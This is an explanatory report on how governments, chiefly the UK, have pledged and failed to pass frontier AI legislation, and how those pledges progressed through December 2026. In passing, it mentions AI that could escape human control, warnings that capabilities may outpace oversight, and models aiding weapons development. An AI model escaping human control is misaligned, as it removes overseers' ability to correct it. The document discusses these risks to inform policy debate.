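# Government promises of AI legislation and how countries regulate frontier AI

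## What is frontier AI, and by what steps does a promise become law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several governments have promised to regulate the companies that build them. Some of those promises have become law, as in the European Union, but others have not. A promise must pass through many steps before it binds any company, and who can block it along the way depends on the country.

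### The basic terms

A model is a very large file of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous datasets and keeps adjusting those numbers until the model's output improves. People use the model as part of a system, which also includes a chat window, filters that block some requests, and any tools the model can operate. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the one that puts it to use is the deployer. A bank that builds its customer helpline on another company's model is a deployer, while a company that sells a chatbot based on its own model is both. Anyone drafting a law has to decide which of the two owes each duty. Only the developer can change how the model is trained, but the deployer usually knows more about where it is used and whom it affects.

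The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters, and they hold what the model has learned. Some developers publish them. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, reuse or modify it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, which stays on the developer's own servers. An order to withdraw a dangerous model might therefore work well against a closed model, but it comes too late for an open-weight one.

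Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are very large: the European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a machine, not the size of a training run.)

Frontier AI has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) groups the definitions in use. The safety commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul define frontier AI in relative terms, as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Another definition also requires that a model's capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Governments have often preferred to define frontier AI by compute. Some sceptics regard the whole category as hype.

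The relative definitions also differ from one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves out systems and includes only models that outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under both definitions, the threshold rises automatically as AI improves. This keeps the category small, but it also means a model can drop out only because its rivals have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before.

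Compute is convenient to regulate by because developers can count it and can estimate it before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure. That compromise has been getting worse because much of the recent gain in capability has come from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computation while the model is in use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A figure for initial training leaves these out. Fixed thresholds also become outdated because frontier training compute doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that only the very largest run crosses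 when a law passes will soon be far below the frontier.

AI is in everything from spam filters to medical scanners, but one reason to regulate frontier models separately is that so few organisations can make them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and then only once or twice a year. A rule for these companies would leave nearly all of the software industry alone. A second reason is that one model is used in many products, so if its developer leaves out a safeguard, those products lack it too. A third is that some of the risks are severe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would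 help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report also cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The first reason is probably the weakest, because if open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, as *Beyond the Binary* claims, dangerous capabilities will soon spread beyond a handful of firms.

### From promise to enforced rule

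The British sequence is a convenient one to follow, because the government publishes a manual for the officials who have to carry it out.

**Pledge.** A promise to legislate usually first appears in an election manifesto or a minister's speech. The most formal British version is the King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads out to open a session of Parliament. It lists the bills the government intends to introduce, though the Institute for Government's *King's Speech* notes that ministers can introduce others. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, adds that the list can include bills the government intends only to publish in draft.

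Before a bill gets that far, the department behind it must bid for a slot from a Cabinet committee, which receives about twice as many bids as it has slots, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). Until the committee agrees, ministers should not promise a bill in the coming session; the approved phrase is that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". A promise can therefore fail at this stage without anyone opposing it, for example because another department's bill looked more urgent, the policy was not ready, or officials found a way to get much the same result without a new act. A change of prime minister can reopen the whole list, although the law firm DLA Piper, in *Westminster Watch* (2026), expects manifesto commitments to still have some influence on a successor from the same party.

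**Consultation.** The government may publish a green paper, which invites discussion, and then a white paper, which sets out more detailed proposals, with one or more rounds of public comment. This stage doesn't end in a vote, so a government that has lost interest can drop the plan without announcing it.

**Draft bill.** Governments first publish some bills in draft, so that a parliamentary committee can take evidence and suggest changes. This step is optional and slow. Vague promises cause difficulty at this stage because lawyers cannot draft a rule for "the most powerful models" until someone decides which models those are. Ministers who agreed on the promise may disagree about that definition.

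**Bill.** Once ministers introduce the bill, each House debates its principles, goes through it line by line, considers amendments and votes. The two Houses must then agree on the same wording, which can mean sending the bill back and forth several times. Government bills are rarely defeated at the first main vote, according to the UK government's *Legislative process*. Running out of time is a more common danger. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends fails unless Parliament passes a motion to carry it over, as Full Fact explains in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). Amendments can also change a bill so that it passes but no longer does what the pledge described.

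**Act and start date.** Royal Assent turns the bill into an act, but the act may not have any practical effect yet. Most provisions start either after a set period, commonly two months, or on a date that the government chooses later. In the second case, ministers can put off choosing a date and so delay a law that Parliament has already passed.

**Secondary legislation and codes.** Acts often leave the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers or agencies make under powers in the act, or to a code of practice. Much of the substance of AI law is likely to sit there, because legislators are wary of fixing technical numbers in a text that takes years to amend. A duty that depends on regulations has no specific content until someone writes them.

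The last step is **enforcement**. A regulator has to check that companies comply, which takes legal powers, staff who understand the technology, and evidence that does not come only from the company under inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are right, or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

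### Who can start a law, and who can stop it

In Britain, a government with a majority decides nearly everything about the parliamentary timetable. Standing Order 14 of the House of Commons gives government business priority on every sitting day, with some exceptions. Lilly's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?* lists these as 13 Fridays for bills from individual members, 20 days for opposition parties and 35 days for topics that backbenchers choose. Only about 5% of the members' own bills introduced in the decade before Lilly wrote became law. Government legislation gets at most about a third of the hours in the Commons chamber, so ministers have to choose which bills get time. When a promised bill fails to appear under a majority government, the most likely explanation is that ministers disagreed about it or preferred other bills, rather than that Parliament prevented it.

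In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws in most fields. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where the national governments sit, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it explains why. A party that promises AI legislation in a European Parliament election is therefore promising to ask the Commission for it. Once the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council can each rewrite the text, and it becomes law only if they agree on identical wording.

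Most of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, informal meetings between representatives of all three institutions. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of the laws that pass do so by the start of the second reading. This figure doesn't show how many proposals fail. The first reading has no time limit, so a proposal that the governments dislike can stall there without being voted down.

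In the United States, only members of Congress can introduce a bill, though they sometimes do so at the president's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* contrasts this with most other democracies, where a prime minister or chancellor originates legislation. A president's promise of an AI law is therefore closer to a promise to persuade Congress to pass one. The bill goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair picks the few that will get serious attention. In the House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority party decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text within the two years of a single Congress, or supporters have to start again. The president can then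 veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path as "rarely predictable".

Presidents get round this with executive orders. An order is quick because it needs no vote, but it has legal force only if it uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Courts can review it, and it cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has approved. Most importantly, the next president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one such order, which required federal contractors to tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced the requirement in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George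 W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

American states can pass their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. Each has a legislature and a governor who can sign or veto its bills, so a developer can have duties in one state that it does not have in another. Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which lawyers call preemption, but it must first pass that law through the procedure just described.

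### Who can enforce what

These routes produce instruments of very different strength, and news reports often describe all of them as "regulation".

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature; in some countries also the courts | Whichever regulators, prosecutors or courts the statute empowers |
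| Executive order | The US president | The same or a later president; the courts; Congress, where it delegated the power | Federal agencies, and only under powers that the Constitution or a statute supplies |
| Code of practice | A public body, often with industry | The body that issued it | Nobody on the strength of the code alone; a regulator, through the act behind it |
| Voluntary commitment | A company | The company | Nobody |

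Codes of practice cause the most confusion because their legal force depends on the act behind them. A code is only advice unless an act lets developers show that they have met a legal duty by following it. Departing from the code is then risky, even though the code itself is not binding.

Voluntary practices can also become legal duties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are written policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, until a law requires it to have one and follow it. A few jurisdictions have begun to write practices of this kind into law. Testing before release can remain voluntary even when a government does it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body with no regulatory powers, examines new models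 by agreement with their developers, who can legally refuse.

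## What does the wording of a pledge reveal about the law to come?

Most pledges to regulate frontier AI are a sentence or two long. Their wording shows which decisions a government has made and which it has put off, but not what the eventual act will contain. Britain is a useful case because its ministers have reworded their promise several times since 2024.

### Six questions to ask of a pledge

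A minister might promise that, in the next session of Parliament, the government will introduce a bill requiring any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents to a named regulator within three days. Real pledges are almost never this complete, but this invented one is useful for comparison because it covers six questions.

1. Whom does the pledge address? Companies that train models, not those that use them.
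2. What triggers the duty? Training above 10^26 FLOP.
3. What is the duty? Reporting serious incidents within three days.
4. Who enforces it? The named regulator.
5. By when will the law come? In the next session.
6. How strong is the verb? "Will introduce a bill" is about as strong as a British pledge gets.

The scope of the law depends on whom it applies to and what triggers its obligations. Politicians usually find it easy to name whom the law applies to but hard to set the trigger, because they have to decide what counts as a frontier model. The burden on developers depends mostly on what the law makes them do. A pledge of "requirements" could mean publishing a safety policy, which a developer can do in a few weeks, or a licensing scheme, which could stop it from releasing a model at all.

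A deadline lets outsiders check whether a pledge was kept, but it guarantees little. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission, but the Commission didn't propose it until 2021.

The verbs British ministers use in their pledges form a rough scale of commitment. The strongest are "will introduce a bill" and "will legislate", followed by "will seek to legislate", then "consult", and finally "explore" or "consider". A hedged verb doesn't always mean the government is reluctant, since the Cabinet committee may not yet have given the department a slot for its bill.

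The sentences around a pledge can help readers interpret it. If the same government used a firmer verb for something else on the same page, it probably chose the weaker one on purpose. Readers also benefit from checking the original, because second-hand accounts can change the wording or meaning. The King's Speech of July 2024 mentioned AI legislation but did not announce a bill, although Tech Monitor reported that it had. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, misquoted "the appropriate legislation" as "the most appropriate legislation". The misquotation is harmless, but Tech Monitor's error misinforms companies about whether a bill was announced, which may be what they most need to know.

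### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour published its manifesto in June 2024, three weeks before it won the general election. In a sentence that Computer Weekly quotes in full, the party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

The pledge makes it clear enough that Labour meant to regulate developers, so a bank that builds its helpline on another company's model would fall outside the regulation. This was a change of direction for Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that the previous government had asked existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and had left the development of frontier models alone.

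Labour's pledge only partly defines which companies the law would cover. "Most powerful" requires some threshold, and "handful" means that the threshold must be high, but Labour gave no measure of power. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which companies belonged to the group. "Handful" may also constrain the law more than Labour intended. Because training compute grows so fast, a fixed threshold that caught five companies in one year could catch many more a few years later. To keep the number at a handful, Parliament would have to define the models relative to the best of the day, or let ministers raise the threshold through secondary legislation.

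The manifesto describes the duty only as "binding", which rules out another voluntary code but not much else. It doesn't even strictly require a new act, since ministers can sometimes make binding rules under existing powers. The manifesto also doesn't specify an enforcer. It did promise a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals, but the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, found it unclear whether the office would have any role in overseeing AI regulation.

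Labour's AI pledge has no deadline or title, which stands out because the party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), promises to introduce employment legislation "within 100 days" and names a planned energy law, the Energy Independence Act. The AI pledge is still firmly worded, saying that Labour "will ensure" safe development "by introducing" regulation.

Five weeks later the wording had softened. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the King announced that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to ...". The words "binding" and "handful" were gone, and "companies" had become "those working to develop". The new phrase is wider, since it could include a university laboratory, and it would suit duties that begin before a model is finished. But it is weak evidence of what the law will cover, because the speechwriters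 may have chosen it simply for its sound.

The verb "seek" deserves more weight. In the previous sentence, on workers' rights, the government "will legislate", and the official text names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets. It names no bill after the AI sentence. Elsewhere in the speech, the government will seek to cut health service waiting times, raise school standards and reset relations with Europe, which are outcomes no government can be sure of. The AI sentence is the only one in which the government seeks legislation, which a government with a large majority can introduce whenever it has a draft and parliamentary time. In July 2024 it probably lacked at least one of these, or had not agreed internally on what it wanted.

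The briefing notes, which the government issues with every King's Speech to explain the bills, support the same conclusion. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) has 40 entries, four of them for draft bills, and none is about AI. This is better evidence than the speech's failure to name an AI bill, because the notes include several bills that the King never mentioned, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government could therefore have listed an AI bill there, even as a draft, without including it in the speech. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that ministers had stopped short of proposing any specific laws, and UKTN (2024) reported that the speech did not explicitly commit to a bill.

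Labour's wording in July 2024 indicated that it wanted legal duties for developers rather than users, and that these would apply only above some threshold. There was no bill, and Labour had not specified a regulator, a penalty or a date, or said whether developers would have to test models before release, obtain a licence or report incidents.

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, described a statutory code that would require companies to share test data with the government. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, reports that companies would also have had to tell the government when they planned a system above a certain level of capability, and to run safety tests under independent oversight. Osborne Clarke also reported that Labour meant to put the companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory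 footing. People who followed the party closely could therefore have reasonably guessed that testing and data-sharing would become mandatory. But Labour left these plans out of both formal texts, so it could drop them later without breaking a written promise.

The outgoing Conservative government's position was closer to Labour's than the party rivalry suggests. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers wrote that they would "lay out the case for" targeted, binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models "in the future". Both parties had the same developers in mind and nearly the same trigger for regulation. The difference was almost entirely in the verb, because promising to "lay out the case for" requirements does not commit a government to introducing them.

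The deepfake promise in Labour's manifesto sentence identified a specific act and proposed to ban it. By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could claim to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The sentence's other promise, on developers, had fared worse. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), published that spring, Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for AI legislation, complained that some 20 months after the King's Speech there was still no bill and no consultation. The difference probably had more to do with the subject of each promise than with its wording. A ban on fake intimate images is easy to describe and has few open opponents, which also makes it easier to turn into law.

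Even a precisely worded pledge may not soon become law. The manifesto named an Energy Independence Act, but the briefing notes of July 2024 contain no such bill. The notes do list the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it was still before the House of Lords in October 2026.

### What ministers have promised since

In 2025 people in government began talking about a "comprehensive" AI bill. That word is less specific than "the handful of companies" because it leaves open who else the bill would cover, even though it sounds like a stronger commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data policy, had welcomed the 2024 plan only as a first step towards wider legislation, so a broader bill was closer to what it wanted. A broader bill also takes longer to prepare and gives more departments a reason to object.

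By November 2025 the wording was weaker again. A minister told the House of Lords that the government would keep Parliament updated on "any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The word "any" makes both the consultation and the law optional. The government gave no date, but *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* (Hersey, 2025) reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate that draft legislation could appear in April or May 2026 if the government opened a consultation in late October. In February 2026 Narayan wrote, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This was close to the previous government's position, although "vast majority" left room for an exception for frontier systems.

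Two statements from the autumn of 2026 are more prominent. Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four "guardrails" for AI on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The table compares all five pledges using the same questions.

| | Manifesto, June 2024 | King's Speech, July 2024 | "Comprehensive" bill, 2025 | AI minister, 12 October 2026 | Prime minister's guardrails, 30 November 2026 |
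|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Companies developing the most powerful models | Those working to develop the most powerful models | Unclear, but probably more than frontier developers | Nobody in particular | Other governments; developers by request |
| Trigger | "Most powerful", "handful" | "Most powerful" | None given | "Wherever necessary" | None given |
| Duty | "Binding regulation" | "Requirements" | None given | None given | Human control, openness about risks, quick incident reports, independent checks |
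| Enforcer | None | None | None | None | None; independent experts would check |
| Date | None | None | No firm date | None | None for a law; talks during the UK's 2027 G20 presidency |
| Verb | "Will ensure … by introducing" | "Will seek to establish" | Spoken of, with no bill published | "Will legislate", on a condition | Calls for an international agreement |

Narayan's pledge was "We will legislate wherever necessary." The verb is as firm as the one the King used for workers' rights in 2024, but the condition removes most of the commitment because the government decides what is necessary. If no bill ever appears, ministers can say that none was needed and nobody could show that they had broken their word, so the pledge reveals nothing about the law to come.

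The Cabinet Office's press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is more informative. It said the government would "explore strengthening parts of" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how operators could identify and report near misses. The aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so the duties might well fall on the people who run those services instead of the companies that train the models. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A licensing regime could be built on that statement, because it is clear about who must act and what they must do, but it was only advice, with no law behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that there would be amendments to the bill, which is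 much firmer than the government's own word, "explore".

Nuala Polo, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her objections concern three of the six questions, those about enforcement, date and duty.

The government has a case for keeping its wording loose. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argued that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. On this view, expertise and institutions matter at least as much as statutes, and rushing out a law that the state cannot enforce protects nobody. He added that developers distribute capable models openly and across borders, so no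 country can solve the problem alone. The Cabinet Office also wanted to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Narayan had said earlier that month that the government needed a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

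The argument for flexibility is partly persuasive, because technical thresholds do become outdated and a minister who names a number in a speech may be held to it for years. But the factory example only partly supports it. Parliament created the inspectors and gave them their powers in the Factory Act of 1833, whereas the AI Security Institute has expertise but no such act. The argument also applies much more to some of the six questions than to others. The government could leave the threshold open and still say which body will enforce the rules or when it will begin a consultation, since neither depends on how the technology develops. A simpler explanation is that ministers had not made up their minds. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported four days before the speech that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which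 risks they should address.

Burnham's guardrails have the opposite weakness. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents them as aims for an international agreement he hopes to conclude, the "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, report incidents quickly, and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. The last guardrail, that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it, is vaguer.

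A lawyer could draft clauses from the middle two, but not from "requirements". Of the five texts, the guardrails are therefore the best guide to what a British law might contain, though they are among the weakest promises that there will be one. Burnham called on other countries to agree and asked companies to be transparent, but he did not commit the government to a bill on frontier models. His office made a firmer domestic commitment in the same statement, saying that the government "will pass" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and specifying the organisations it covers, a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks and tougher fines. This repeats the pattern of July 2024, with a named bill for one subject and only an aspiration for frontier AI.

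### How often do parties keep their promises?

Political scientists have found that politicians keep more of their promises than voters tend to assume. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017, *American Journal of Political Science*), the largest comparison, covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Researchers in this field search manifestos for statements definite enough to test, then check what the government did and grade each pledge as fully fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled.

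Many of the parties that entered government kept a large share of their pledges. Parties that governed alone did best, whether or not they had a majority in the legislature. Coalition parties, which have to trade policies with their partners, did worse, but they were more likely to keep a pledge if they held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar one. Labour governed alone after 2024 with a large majority, so judging by this record alone, an AI law was likely.

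There are several reasons to doubt that bet. One is that headline fulfilment rates often combine fully and partially kept pledges. That is reasonable for a study of whether parties try to do what they promised, but it is little help to a developer deciding what to prepare for. Suppose Parliament amended the cyber bill to make frontier developers report serious incidents, and did nothing else. A researcher could fairly code the manifesto pledge as partially fulfilled, and it would count as a success in the headline rate. Developers would have one reporting duty, whereas Kyle had once described compulsory testing under independent oversight.

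The rates also cover only testable pledges. "Binding regulation" on developers would probably qualify. "Seek to establish the appropriate legislation" might not, because a government could claim to have kept it by holding a few meetings, and "legislate wherever necessary" almost certainly would not. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often governments keep vague promises.

The pledges in such a sample also differ greatly in how hard they are to keep. A party can fulfil a promise not to raise a tax by doing nothing, and a promise to spend more on schools by passing a budget it has to pass anyway. A frontier AI law needs a definition that experts still dispute, a regulator with scarce skills, parliamentary time, and the cooperation of companies mostly based abroad. An average over thousands of pledges is therefore some guide to how governments behave in general, but a very poor guide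 to what will happen to a bill with all of these problems.

Farnsworth (2026), in *Just Words?*, a study of Labour's 2024 manifesto, observes that people often describe manifestos as contracts with voters, but that they are also strategic texts in which a party defines problems and communicates its identity. Labour's sentence on AI fits both descriptions. By promising "binding" regulation for a "handful" of companies, Labour shows that it takes the risks seriously and reassures all other technology companies that they have nothing to fear. The pledge can serve these purposes in a campaign whether or not anyone has started drafting the bill.

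The general rate is still a useful starting point if we adjust it for later evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the record of single-party governments gave the AI pledge an 80% chance of fulfilment, or odds of four to one. Suppose also that a pledge that will eventually fail is four times as likely as one that will succeed to have produced no bill and no consultation after 20 months. The odds then fall to one to one, a 50% chance. With a ratio of ten instead of four, the chance is a little under 30%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but any plausible value makes fulfilment much less likely than the general rate suggests. Some optimism is still justified, because this Parliament can run until 2029 and researchers normally judge a pledge over a government's whole term.

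## What became of the United Kingdom's promise of a frontier AI law?

By early December 2026, almost two and a half years after Labour won power promising binding rules, the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI or set a date for one. Ministers had planned a short bill and then a much wider one, but neither reached Parliament.

### The short bill of 2024

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 relied on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection. Each would apply five principles to AI in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Ministers created no AI regulator and, at first, gave the principles no legal force. This approach suited hospitals and banks that used AI, because regulators already supervised them, but no regulator was responsible for supervising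 the companies that trained the models.

Ministers dealt with those companies by agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) intended to make such tests a focus of its work, but then failed to get access to some developers' models. MPs asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access. They did not think Britain needed an AI act straight away. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2024, they judged the sector-by-sector approach right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it fell short.

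According to a later Guardian report, Labour first planned to address the access problem with a short, narrowly drafted bill within months of taking office. The bill would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing. It should have been among the easiest AI bills to pass, since it required one thing of a few companies and the testing body already existed. It was also modest, because it would not have created a power to stop a model's release.

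Ministers still had not published the bill by February 2025. The Guardian reported that month, citing Labour sources, that they had hoped to publish it before Christmas and now did not expect to do so before the summer. One source said there were still no firm proposals for its contents. The government had apparently announced its intention in the King's Speech before it had settled the policy.

### How the bill grew

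In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, which did not open until May 2026. The new bill would cover copyright as well as safety. Developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music that belong to other people, and many owners want payment or the right to refuse. Peers had spent that spring trying to amend an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. Ministers resisted, and a wider AI bill gave them another place to deal with the issue.

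It also made the bill much harder to write, because compulsory testing concerned a few developers and one institute, while copyright brought in publishers, musicians, film studios and a second government department. The dispute was still unresolved in January 2026, when the Communications and Digital Committee held the seventh evidence session of its *AI and copyright* (2026) inquiry. Peers jointly questioned Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle in the Cabinet post in September 2025, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary.

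The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Three weeks later, Lord Holmes opened a House of Lords debate on whether there was a case for a bill covering AI in every sector, and said that there was, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2026).

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the government had continued to work on compulsory pre-release testing, the main idea of the short bill, until the work lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. If the report is right, the idea lasted about a year longer than the bill.

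### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill. Kendall was still answering questions as secretary of state on 8 July (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). Two weeks later, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that an urgent question about the department's closure had put the new administration under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

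Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior minister in that department, joined the Cabinet as AI minister. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to create the post, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office.

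The new government first set out a formal position on 7 September, in written ministerial statement HCWS314, which updated Parliament on AI policy and listed no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI act and a single regulator. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the committee wanted duties in proportion to each system's risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. It had already heard the government's case in February, when it questioned Narayan.

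More than 70 other MPs and peers wanted to go further and asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), published on 15 September.

Narayan then argued at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he argued, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

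Narayan's argument is weak. Breese recounts that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told reporters it overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners, so a developer with enough money could buy licences or take the risk. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest case the British courts have heard, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator. Getty dropped its training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

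The Getty case shows why the argument would fail even if Narayan were right about the law. A restriction on training in Britain does not affect a model that an American company trains in America and sells to British customers. The argument about the lack of data centres has the same limitation. Both points might justify leaving out a clause on British training runs, but the 2024 plan was about testing models, and the institute can test a model wherever its developer trained it.

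### The committee's bill and the prime minister's answer

The most detailed proposal for a British law came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It concluded that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. The governing Labour Party holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, including that of the chair, Liam Byrne, so the proposal did not come only from the opposition.

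The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, it wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a model's release;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

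Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the decision. Keeping enforcement separate has a practical advantage because the institute depends on companies for access and information, and they may be less open with a body that can also shut down their products.

The committee argues for binding rules partly because of what developers told it. They said they would not release unsafe models, but MPs found that each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges for itself whether it has met it. Such a promise might be sincere, but the public would have no way to check it. The committee also thinks one act would not be enough, and recommends combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights and remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse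 and an international convention. That is a lot for one session, and a government that tried to fit it all into one bill could repeat the mistake of 2025.

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee and read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed its uncertainty. The committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) also records him saying that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out the four guardrails he wanted other countries to accept.

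When asked whether the government would introduce a bill, he did not commit to one. He indicated that agreement on common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to a paraphrase in the trade publication Business Quarter. The statement from 10 Downing Street the same day is consistent with that paraphrase. It includes a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but no mention of an AI bill.

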